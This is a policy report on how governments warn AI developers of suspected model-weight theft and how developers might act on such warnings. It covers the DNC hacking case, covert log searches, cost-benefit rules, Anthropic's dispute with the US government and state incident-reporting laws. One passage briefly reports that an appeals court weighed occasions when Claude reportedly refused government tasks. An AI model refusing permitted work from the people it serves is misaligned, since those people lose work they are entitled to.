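Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its partnerships with defence companies to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. They published this proposal before NSPM-11 ordered something similar. They also want ODNI to combine what the government knows about AI risks, including what CAISI learns from companies. ODNI would then build channels "at appropriate classification levels" to other agencies and industry.

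The single office proposed in the memo would help at an earlier stage, by making analysts who collect reports about foreign laboratories more likely to notice that two agencies each have part of the same story, or that three reports repeat one engineer's boast. Its staff would also know whom to call at each developer. But the CIA would presumably still control its own source's report, and the memo doesn't explain how the office would persuade the CIA to release more.

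Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would be the largest change. It would be a permanent organisation with secure rooms, classified computers and security-cleared staff from both government and industry. Companies would share in governing it. Information would flow in both directions. Companies would report signs of misuse or foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Firewalls would stop the government from using these reports to punish the companies, and the centre would neither collect foreign intelligence nor enforce the law.

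Developer A would benefit most from the centre if one of its own employees already worked there with a clearance. That person could identify the model from its codename and suggest which records to search on the day the report arrived. But Hersman designed the centre mainly for the misuse of AI in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and would start with biology. Weight theft would have to be added at a later stage or covered under "foreign targeting". The ban on proprietary information could also exclude some of the storage records that would confirm or rule out a theft. The centre would need clearances, buildings, legal agreements and probably money from Congress, which is a lot to set up for a kind of theft that nobody has publicly confirmed.

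The proposals are compatible. Rosen and Covino's proposal best suits a secret report about one company, because it gives the developer a contact at an agency that already handles such reports. Giving two or three people at each frontier developer security clearances in advance would bring some of the benefit of Hersman's centre much sooner.

### How Britain does it

Fewer organisations deliver these warnings in Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and helps them after serious attacks, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The people who deliver a warning therefore work for the agency that may have collected the intelligence. MI5, the domestic security service, runs the National Protective Security Authority, which advises companies on spies and disloyal staff.

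Since Parliament amended the Intelligence Services Act in 2016, GCHQ has been allowed to give advice and help on protecting information to any organisation it considers appropriate, or to the general public. A British developer therefore does not need a defence contract to receive this help. American law is unclear on whether a developer needs one.

The NCSC's Early Warning service is free to British organisations. A company registers its internet addresses, and the NCSC alerts it if they appear in reports of malicious activity, some of them from non-public sources. As in the Pentagon's trial, the customer benefits from restricted information without seeing it, but Early Warning doesn't block anything. The NCSC also takes on part-time staff from industry through its Industry 100 scheme, which gives some company employees a clearance and a working relationship with the agency before a crisis.

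British vetting depends more on how long someone has lived in the UK than on citizenship, although some posts and documents are open only to British nationals. A foreign-born engineer at a London laboratory could therefore be allowed to hear a warning that a colleague of the same nationality in California could not.

An American intelligence report stays under American control when it reaches London. For example, the CIA might share with GCHQ a source's claim that a laboratory had targeted Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would then need the CIA's consent before telling anyone at the company. Meanwhile, the FBI might be preparing to tell Google in California. The two governments would have to agree on one text, or the company could receive two versions of the same claim and mistake them for independent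 reports.

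## Acting on a warning that few employees may read

Suppose Developer A's security chief has heard the agency's full report in a one-time briefing, while everyone else at the company is allowed to see only the tear line or nothing. The chief now has to assign other people work based on the warning.

An actionable warning tells the recipient what to look for, where to look and by when. For Developer A, it might describe large transfers of one model's files from the storage machines before the summer, and add that the company should look within a week because the oldest logs are about to expire. A warning that foreign spies are interested in AI developers only raises concern, because it applies to every developer at all times.

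In September 2016, congressional leaders wrote to the head of the association of state election directors about threats to voting systems. They blamed only "malefactors". In his minority views in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, Senator Ron Wyden complained that the word did not convey the threat from a hostile state. But even if the letter had named Russia, election officials would not have learned from that which records to check.

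### Seven months of calls to a help desk

In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins called the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The switchboard sent him to the help desk, which passed him to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the committee's IT. Hawkins said that hackers known as "the Dukes", whom the FBI linked to the Russian government, had broken into at least one computer. *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016) reports that Tamene later wrote in an internal memo that he could not tell the call from a prank.

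In the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017), Tamene testified under oath that Hawkins told him how a suspicious web address ended, but not the full address, the time of the traffic or the computer it came from. Hawkins also asked him to search discreetly so that the intruders would not notice. Tamene's team found nothing, and he put his concern at four or five out of ten.

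Hawkins kept calling in October. Tamene wrote in his memo that he did not return the calls because he had nothing to report, but he told the House Intelligence Committee that he took every call, except perhaps a few he missed, and searched again each time. *The DNC's Evolving Story About When They Knew They Were Targeted* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, suggests that Tamene was protecting himself when he blamed Hawkins for not identifying himself properly. In November, Hawkins told Tamene that a DNC computer was sending data to Russia.

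They met in February 2016. Hawkins brought strips of paper listing the times of suspicious traffic in December, but still didn't provide the internet addresses involved. Tamene called the times "hugely helpful" and had his team check the logs for November to January, but they again found nothing. By March, after at least two meetings, the team was satisfied that Hawkins really worked for the FBI.

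On 28 April, DNC staff noticed someone opening several users' password vaults on a server. The intruder was a second Russian group, not the one the FBI had warned about. The committee hired the security firm CrowdStrike, whose tools found both groups within about 15 days. According to CrowdStrike (2020), the operation to remove them began on 10 June and took two or three days.

Doubts about the caller explain only part of the delay, because Tamene's team still found nothing after meeting him. The FBI had not given them precise information, and their tools were not good enough to find the hackers without it. CrowdStrike's quick success suggests that the committee could have found the Dukes months earlier if it had hired such a firm in the autumn. But the committee's chairwoman and chief executive told Lipton and colleagues that nobody had informed them of the early warnings. Tamene had reported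 each conversation to his supervisor, who apparently did not pass the reports on.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later found communication inadequate on both sides but thought the FBI should have gone to more senior people much sooner. The bureau had no formal process for doing so, according to CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies*. The committee also wanted the FBI to declassify more information for network defenders and to identify people with clearances whom it could brief, according to FCW's *Senate's latest Russia report backs new rules for cyber vendors* (2020).

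A frontier developer has a far larger security team than the DNC had and would probably search better, but it could still lose weeks if the first call reached the wrong person. It can avoid this by giving the FBI the name of someone who can authorise a search and pay for outside help. That person can check a caller's identity by calling the FBI back on a published number.

### Searching without saying why

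At the DNC, the warning reached a technician but not the leaders. At Developer A, the security chief knows why a search is necessary, but the engineers who understand the storage logs may not. The table lists the steps the chief can take, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Step | What colleagues notice | What an intruder notices |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | An administrator sees that automatic deletion is off | Nothing, unless the intruder can see the logging settings |
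| Search under a routine pretext, such as an audit | Engineers see which models and months the search covers | Little if engineers search copies of the logs, more if they search live machines |
| Replace passwords and keys | Everyone has to log in again | Stolen logins stop working |
| Restrict access to weights | Researchers lose access and ask why | A hijacked researcher's account can no longer open the files |
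| Isolate systems | Work on those machines slows or stops | The connection goes dead |
| Delay a training run | Hundreds of staff hear of it, and probably suppliers and investors too | Anyone reading internal messages learns that the company fears for its next model |

Preserving logs comes first because it takes little effort and the company can't do it later. The company can also ask staff to do it with little explanation, since its lawyers often tell them to keep records for a lawsuit.

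The search needs more care, because engineers can guess what the secret report is about if the chief asks for every transfer of one unreleased model during one spring. The chief could instead ask who has opened any model's weights in the past year. This takes longer but hides which model and months matter. It also avoids a false cover story, which colleagues might resent if they found out. But engineers who think they are doing a routine audit may ignore something odd, so the chief should ask them to report every transfer they can't explain. Before leaving the briefing, the chief should also ask the agency which instructions to engineers it will allow, because a precise enough instruction could itself disclose classified information.

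Searching live machines can alert an intruder. In April 2016 the FBI sent Tamene a sample script to run on the DNC's computers. His team ran a modified version in May, and he later said that the original would have alerted the hackers immediately. The team also discussed the intrusion on systems outside the DNC's network, in case the hackers were reading their messages.

Replacing passwords alerts the intruder, who may hide better or steal faster if they have another way in. Investigators therefore often watch until they have found every way in, then close them all at once. At the DNC, this took about six weeks from the discovery on 28 April. According to a 2018 US indictment of Russian officers, the hackers stole thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server in late May and early June, while CrowdStrike was at work.

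Waiting is even riskier with model weights, because a thief needs only one complete copy. Developer A could reduce the risk by quietly limiting how fast its storage machines can send data out. Copying the files could then take weeks, which would give investigators time to look for other ways a thief could get in.

The later steps are hard to hide. When the DNC told all its employees to leave their laptops in the office on 10 June, some thought they were being fired, according to Vicky Ward's *The Russian Expat Leading the Fight to Protect America*. Restricting access to weights is easier to explain, because RAND recommends it for every developer. If Developer A restricts access to the weights of all its models at once, the change does not reveal which model prompted it.

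### When the suspect may be a colleague

If the thief may be an employee, different people need to carry out the same steps. An administrator who manages the logs could alter them before anyone copies them, so Developer A might have an outside firm make the copy. Removing one person's access would warn that person, so Developer A might remove the whole team's access to avoid singling anyone out.

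Suppose the foreign laboratory uses the internal codename of A's model, which only thirty people at A know. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the chance of theft is 24% and the chance that one of the thirty was involved is half that. The average chance for each person is then 0.4%. If six of them come from the laboratory's country, and investigators think each of the six is three times as likely to be the thief as each of the other 24, the chance for each of the six is only about 0.9%. The other 24 together account for 57% of the insider risk, so a company that investigates only the six will probably miss an insider thief even if the investigators' assumption is right.

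The Taiwanese-born American physicist Wen Ho Lee suffered from this kind of suspicion. In the 1990s, US officials had intelligence suggesting that China had obtained secrets about an American warhead, and investigators soon focused on Lee, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information but never with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count in 2000, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had committed an offence by copying classified files, but investigators had not shown that he gave the warhead secrets to China, and a later government review criticised them for narrowing their search too early.

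A fairer search starts with what people did. In his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith recommended looking at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity "while protecting civil liberties and openness". Developer A could check all thirty people's records for unexplained transfers and look more closely only at those with one. It would also have good reason to investigate someone with an undisclosed job at the foreign laboratory, but not someone who merely holds a passport from the laboratory's country.

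Good records can also clear employees of suspicion. After the DNC's emails appeared online, conspiracy theorists blamed an employee instead of Russia. Tamene told the House Intelligence Committee that his team and CrowdStrike had examined logs, laptops and servers for signs of unauthorised access by staff and found nothing to support the theory.

### What a fruitless search proves

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden chips on circuit boards made by the American company Supermicro. According to EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018), the story claimed that in 2015 Amazon had found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" on a server that Supermicro had assembled. Amazon and Apple, which used the company's servers, denied the story. Apple said that it had investigated several times, found nothing and was under no order to keep quiet.

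Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) said the firm had tested a "representative sample" of boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board pictured in the story, boards bought by companies named in it, and newer boards. Bloomberg defended its reporting and later wrote about the allegations again.

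The letter does not say how many boards the firm tested. If spies had altered every board of one type, testing a single board might have revealed it. If they had altered one in a thousand, a test of 100 random boards would miss them all about 90% of the time. Supermicro also had a commercial interest in the result.

Better evidence against the story is that customers and independent researchers had access to thousands of boards, but nobody publicly produced an altered one. Dark Reading's *Supermicro* reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the attack "plausible in theory" but gave the story no credence without a chip. The heads of US intelligence and homeland security also said they had seen no evidence for the story, as Supermicro pointed out in a later statement.

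How much a fruitless search lowers the chance of theft depends on how likely the search was to find a real one. Suppose the chance of theft is 24% and a search of the surviving logs would find a real theft 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of theft falls to about 9% by Bayes' rule. If most of the logs have expired and the search would find a real theft only 20% of the time, the chance of theft falls only to about 20%. Nobody outside Developer A can repeat its search, so the security chief should report which records the engineers searched and what those records could have shown, as well as the result.

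### Which steps are worth their cost

A protective step is worth taking when the probability of theft is greater than the step's cost divided by the loss it would still prevent. Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide, for instance, when a town should salt its roads. The network rebuild described earlier is another example.

Suppose Developer A can spend $20 million to replace its credentials and restrict access to weights, or $80 million to delay a training run while it rebuilds the network. If there has been a theft, either step would prevent a loss of $200 million. The cheaper step is worth taking if the probability of theft is above 10% (20 ÷ 200 = 0.1), and the delay is worth it above 40%. If the source's report is treated as office gossip, the estimate is 24% and only the cheaper step is worth taking. If the report and the resemblance between the models are counted as independent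 evidence, the estimate is 49% and either step is worth its cost.

Issuing new credentials and accepting the delay are both worth doing only if they prevent different losses. If new credentials would already shut the thief out, the delay would prevent little more and may not be worth $80 million, however likely the theft is. The company should therefore work out what the cheaper step would leave unprotected before it considers the more expensive one.

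The rule also depends on which losses the company can still prevent. It can't recall weights that a thief has already copied, so the $200 million has to be losses from future thefts, such as the theft of the next model. If the chance that a thief still has access is half the chance that a theft occurred, the 24% becomes 12% and the 49% becomes about 25%. At either estimate, the cheaper step is still worth its cost but the delay is not.

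A search can also change the decision. Even the $20 million step is no longer worth its cost after the thorough search, which lowers the chance from 24% to 9%, but it is still worth it after the poor search, which lowers the chance only to 20%. The company should search first if it can do so quickly, but an active thief could copy the next model while the engineers are still reading logs.

### When most warnings prove false

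Repeated false alarms may teach a company to ignore warnings. Even if an agency's estimates are accurate, about three in four warnings that give a 24% chance of theft will be false. A company that receives five such independent warnings has a 25% chance that all five are false. If it spends $20 million responding to each, it could spend $100 million without finding a theft. The security chief may then find it hard to get anyone to search after a sixth warning.

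Tornado warnings provide some evidence of this danger. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. The effect may be weaker for a developer, which has more time than a family in a tornado's path and can ask questions. But unlike the family, the developer may never learn whether a warning was false.

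One remedy is to state the probability. In experiments published in 2015 by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people deciding whether to treat a town's roads against ice made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. A security chief who has told colleagues to expect three out of four warnings to be false is also less likely to lose their trust when a search finds nothing.

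Another remedy is to match the response to the probability that the warning is true. If a developer responds to a 5% chance of theft only by preserving logs and running a short search, a false alarm wastes little effort. The developer can also tell the agency what it searched and what it found, so that the agency can reconsider its source before sending another warning. In 2023, the State Department analysts who caught the intrusion into Microsoft's email service were following up an alert that had given false alarms before. They could check the alert themselves, and a developer is more likely to follow up a warning if the agency names particular records to check.

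These remedies do not help much if an agency sends vague warnings mainly to protect itself from blame. A company can reasonably give such warnings less attention, as long as it tells the agency what information was missing.

### What a board can decide without the evidence

A company's directors usually can't read the secret report or judge whether its source is reliable. But to apply the cost rule, they need only the likelihood and its plausible range, the cost of each step, and the loss that step would still prevent. The agency has to approve the likelihood for release to people without security clearances, and the company can estimate the rest.

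Before any warning arrives, the board can decide how long the company keeps logs, who receives warnings, and how much the security chief may spend without its approval. At Developer A, a standing limit of $20 million would let the chief replace credentials the same day, while delaying a training run would still need a board vote.

Secrecy also gives the security chief unusual power over the board. A chief who wants a larger budget could exaggerate a warning that no director is allowed to read, and even an honest chief could misunderstand it. The board can ask the agency to brief a second person, perhaps a director with a clearance, and to confirm the likelihood in an unclassified note. If the agency refuses both, the board can still approve cheap steps but has good reason to hesitate over expensive ones.

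A small group can handle the details. On 29 April 2016, the day after its staff discovered the hackers, the DNC formed a secret committee of its chairwoman, its chief executive and a lawyer, according to a timeline by the Dutch investigative programme Argos. Developer A could choose such a group in advance and agree on which members would step aside because of ties to foreign investors.

The board can also give conditional approval for an expensive step in advance. At 24%, it should not pay $80 million to delay the training run, but it can authorise the delay in case engineers later find an unexplained transfer of the model's files. If they do, the security chief could start the delay at once, without explaining to the directors why anyone had been looking.

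## Which developers are warned

Developer A can prepare for a warning, but a government decides whether to send one. Suppose the CIA's source adds that the laboratory copied A's weights by exploiting a flaw in a storage product. Developers B and C use the same product. Developer D doesn't, but it has a large defence contract and a dozen employees with security clearances. An agency could warn A because it is the suspected victim, B and C because their weights could be stolen the same way, or D because it is a trusted partner.

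A needs everything the agency can release. B and C need to know about the flaw and how to spot an intruder who has used it, but not that A may have lost a model. D has nothing to fix and would mainly learn that a competitor is in trouble. Partnership is therefore a poor reason to warn a company, but a better reason to tell it more once it needs a warning, because D's cleared staff could read a classified report if D were the victim.

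Under American policy, the suspected victim has the strongest claim to a warning. In a 2013 executive order, President Obama told officials to set up a process for quickly sending each cyber threat report to the organisation it identifies as the target. But the order gave companies no right to sue if a report never came. Intelligence agencies have a firmer duty to warn only when people may be hurt. A 2015 directive, which does not cover stolen files, requires an agency that learns of a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or record why it did not.

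### How five developers would fare

| Developer | Suspected victim | Exposed to the same method | Trusted partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large defence contractor | A cleared employee can hear classified details | Existing contacts pass on the notice | Yes |
| Start-up | The FBI delivers an unclassified tear line, if it finds the right person | Agencies may not know what software it runs | Rarely |
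| Developer of openly released weights | A warning helps only with what is still unpublished | Same need as any other developer | Only through other ties |
| Mistral | The warning probably goes through the French government | A public advisory or a French agency may reach it | In France, not the United States |
| Google DeepMind | Google in California, the London office or both may hear | Both countries' agencies can reach it | Yes, in both countries |

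Nobody has to steal weights that a developer has already published. Theft before publication still matters because the developer might find a danger in testing and decide to keep the model private, which it cannot do once a thief has a copy. The developer may also hold training data, code and larger models that it never meant to release.

The American system does not clearly cover Mistral, a French company. NSPM-11 orders partnerships to secure "America's" AI. It also tells the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI threats with allies, which gives American officials a reason to talk to the French government but does not require them to warn Mistral. The FBI could also warn Mistral at its office in California. But American officials might hesitate, because Mistral competes with American developers and a warning would show France how closely the United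 States watches a particular laboratory.

A recent dispute over testing suggests that if Google DeepMind were the victim, Washington might want to tell Google in California before anyone in London. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was because the companies are American. The article does not mention Google, but the same reasoning could apply to a London laboratory with an American parent. British officials who have never seen a model are also less likely to recognise its name in an intercepted message.

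### Who has formal ties now

At least five developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

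The newest tie between the White House and AI developers is a voluntary accord on the companies' internal controls. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. They set dates for the companies to hire outside auditors and convene board committees. None of the announced commitments concerns warnings about theft.

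Together these lists name eight American AI companies. A government that warned only these partners would miss every start-up. There may be other partners, because the White House has kept its framework for testing new models secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism, because outsiders can't learn which companies the framework covers or which "trusted partners" get early access.

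On 4 August 2026 the administration told developers that it would not run these voluntary tests on openly released models. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI discussed the rules with officials that day, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether the policy had changed.

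No published rule makes a warning depend on taking part in the tests, so the exclusion does not stop an agency from warning an open developer. But developers that take part gain contacts in government. A company with both open and closed models can gain them by taking part with its closed models. A developer that publishes all its models would have to make contacts some other way, and without them an agency's first call about a theft might go to the developer's help desk.

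### Anthropic's dispute with the government

Anthropic is the hardest test of whether a government warns developers impartially, because the US government has been in a dispute with the company. The dispute became public in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to bar contractors from using the company's products in government work.

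Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A California court struck down one in August as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that this ruling covers Defense Department work and does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

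The designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

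The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has used Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the White House chief of staff personally approved letting Anthropic continue to supply the agency. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run other companies' latest models on their classified networks, but Mythos could run on older chips.

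On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around the models' safeguards, not a theft. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

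The government issued the June order over an urgent security concern but told the company very little. A theft warning with so little detail would give engineers nothing to search for. A similar order could also lock out some of the people who know a model best just when the company needs them to investigate.

### Would the government still warn Anthropic?

The government has a strong interest in warning Anthropic. A foreign laboratory with a copy of Mythos could use it to attack American networks, and could study it to find weaknesses in a system the NSA uses. The FBI, which would probably deliver the warning, did not make the supply chain designation. There is no public evidence that any agency has withheld a warning from Anthropic, although outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

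But an official who resents a company can delay or weaken a warning without refusing to give it, by asking for another review, cutting a useful date from the tear line or leaving the matter to a slower agency. If the company keeps its logs for only 90 days, the records it needs could be deleted during a delay of a few weeks. So the government's own interest makes a warning likely, but does not guarantee that it will be quick or detailed.

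The company may also be reluctant to reply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court relied partly on occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. After that ruling, a company could reasonably fear that officials would likewise treat evidence of a break-in as further proof that it is a risk. It might then withhold its logs, and the agency would never learn whether its source was right.

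Agencies could extend the record-keeping in the 2015 directive to suspected thefts, so that an official who delayed or withheld a warning would have to write down the reason, which an inspector general could read. They could also promise in writing not to use the logs a company supplies in response to a warning as evidence in a contract dispute. Hersman proposes a similar firewall for her fusion center.

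### NSPM-11's clause on ending contracts

In NSPM-11, the president tells agency heads to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military depends on. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as a message to the whole industry except Anthropic, with a possible waiver for the NSA's use of Mythos.

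An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires the relationship. The White House lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons, along with testing and urgent operations. The agency head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

This clause covers contracts, so an FBI agent who calls Anthropic about a suspected theft does not need a waiver. The waiver matters when sharing depends on a contract. For example, a company that loses the contract its site clearance depends on could also lose the right to keep a classified warning on its premises.

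"Threat intelligence sharing" could also mean that the company tells the agency how hackers are using its models, since the clause doesn't specify who shares with whom. Either way, agency heads can grant the exception but don't have to. An official who wants to keep a useful exchange with an unpopular company has to justify it to the White House, and again when the waiver expires.

### What a warning is worth to competitors and investors

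Even an impartial agency can distort competition by warning one company before another. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, and Intel told some large customers months before the public knew. When the news broke in January 2018, the technology chief of Joyent, a smaller cloud provider, complained that others had gotten a six-month head start. Intel, rather than a government, chose who heard early, but an agency that warned its partners one at a time could produce the same result. If it told B about the storage flaw on Monday and C on Friday, a thief would have four extra days to copy C's weights.

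A warning can also reveal which developer is the suspected victim. Suppose six frontier developers hear that one of them may have had an unreleased model stolen. A developer whose records convince it that it wasn't the victim has five candidates left, or only one if the notice names a product that it shares with just one of the others. It could then tell the suspected victim's customers that the victim is careless, or bring forward its own release because it expects the victim to delay.

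The warning may also be inside information, meaning important facts about a company that investors don't have. American law forbids people to trade shares on such information in breach of a duty of trust, and the ban covers private companies as well as listed ones. An unproven theft can qualify, because the Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

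Suppose a theft would reduce the value of a $100 billion company by $15 billion. At a 24% chance of theft, the expected loss is $3.6 billion, or 3.6% of its value, and many investors would want to know that before buying. If the company is about to sell shares, it may have to disclose the suspicion or postpone the sale, but the agency may not allow disclosure.

Withholding news of a suspected theft from employees does not remove the risk of insider trading, because they may guess. In August 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax asked staff to help with a breach but told some of them that the victim was a client. Jun Ying, an executive, guessed that it was Equifax. He looked up how a breach had affected a competitor's share price, then sold shares worth more than $950,000, and later went to prison for four months. An engineer at Developer A could similarly guess the real reason for a supposedly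 routine audit. The developer could always require its whole security team to get approval before selling shares, because a sudden ban on sales would itself be a clue.

### Can developers warn each other?

If B hears about the storage flaw first, it may want to tell C. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Hersman cites their statement as a precedent for AI, but it is only guidance and does not prevent a private lawsuit.

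The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection as long as Congress keeps it in force. Its antitrust exemption covers companies that exchange threat indicators or help each other investigate and stop an attack. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. So B can send C the address of a hacker's server, but B may lose protection if it also tells C that B's next model will be late, or proposes that they both stop buying from the storage vendor.

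Hersman suggests pooling anonymised data in a central body so companies don't exchange it directly. That would reduce the antitrust risk, but removing a company's name may not hide who sent a report, because there are so few frontier developers.

The agency's handling rules may restrict B more than antitrust law does. CISA and other agencies mark unclassified warnings with a colour. Red means recipients may not pass the warning to anyone else, and green lets them share it within their professional community. If an agency marks everything red out of caution, B can't tell C about the flaw even when B's lawyers have no objection.

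### Should every leading developer hear at once?

A government could avoid favouritism by sending the same tear line at the same time to every developer above a set level of capability. Similarly, since 2000, a listed American company that deliberately gives important news to selected investors has had to publish it at the same time. Equal notice would protect a company in Anthropic's position, because officials could not leave it out without breaking a clear rule.

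Warning every developer would also help when the agency doesn't know who the victim is. Suppose a source says only that a laboratory has "the Americans' new model", and analysts put the chance of a theft at 24%. If six developers are equally likely to be the victim, each has a 4% chance of having been robbed. That is too low to justify rebuilding a network but high enough to justify preserving logs, and the victim will preserve its logs in time only if the agency warns all six.

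Sending all six companies the same notice works badly when the victim is known. The CIA would have to write for the least trusted reader at any of them, so the victim, A, would probably not get the details it needs most. A leak would also be more likely. If three people at each company read the notice and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3% with one company and 17% with six. The other five companies would also spend time looking for a theft that happened elsewhere, and might take the next notice less seriously.

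Officials would also struggle to set the threshold. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that developers and the White House may disagree about which models are "state of the art" enough for the voluntary tests, although models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very probably qualify. Any threshold based on a company's models would exclude suppliers such as Mercor, whose stolen data came from work for leading developers.

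A rule based on capability alone might require the CIA to warn the laboratory it suspects of the theft. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes a wave of open Chinese models that rival top American ones. Limiting the rule to American companies would avoid this problem but exclude France's Mistral. If the rule also covered companies in allied countries, officials would have to decide which ones to trust, which brings back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

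Most of these objections apply to sharing the victim's own warning, not to sharing the method. An agency could give A the full tear line at once, then three days later send a shorter notice about the flaw to every company that runs the storage product. The vendor knows who its customers are, so nobody would have to define "frontier developer", and the notice need not mention a theft. The delay would let A copy its logs before its competitors start guessing what happened. But if thieves are already using the flaw against other companies, the agency should send both messages at once, because thieves could copy B's model within three days.

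## Reporting a suspected theft to regulators

After receiving a warning, Developer A can choose to share what it knows with other companies or the government. The law may also require it to report an incident to a regulator and, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, to tell investors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, usually before anything has gone wrong. A company files an incident report with an authority after a defined event, generally because the law requires it. Investor disclosure is public and is meant to let people judge what the company's shares are worth.

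Telling one agency about a suspected theft does not excuse a company from any duty to report it to another. If a company calls the FBI about a strange file transfer, it is sharing voluntarily, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect some of the information it provides. The company may still have to report the same transfer to a regulator.

### What must have happened, and how sure the company must be

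A legislature can require a report at any of four points. The first is suspicion, when a company has some sign of a theft. The second is reasonable belief, when the known facts would lead a sensible person to think a theft happened. The third is a confirmed incident, when investigators establish that someone copied the weights. The fourth is confirmed harm, when they establish that the theft caused injury or other damage.

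None of the laws below attaches a probability to these words. At 24%, A has a suspicion, but most lawyers would probably say it does not yet have a reasonable belief. At 49%, lawyers could argue either way.

A low standard of certainty does little if the law requires reports only of rare events. New York will require a report as soon as a developer reasonably believes that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury.

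The table compares six sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law and status | Is theft of weights covered? | Must harm follow? | Knowledge that starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Yes | Yes, death or bodily injury | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests |
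| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, death or bodily injury | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, death or bodily injury | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Exempt from public-records requests |
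| EU AI Act, in force, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Named in the Code | Not under the Code, but the Act's own definition requires it | Under the Code, suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough | 5 days under the Code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
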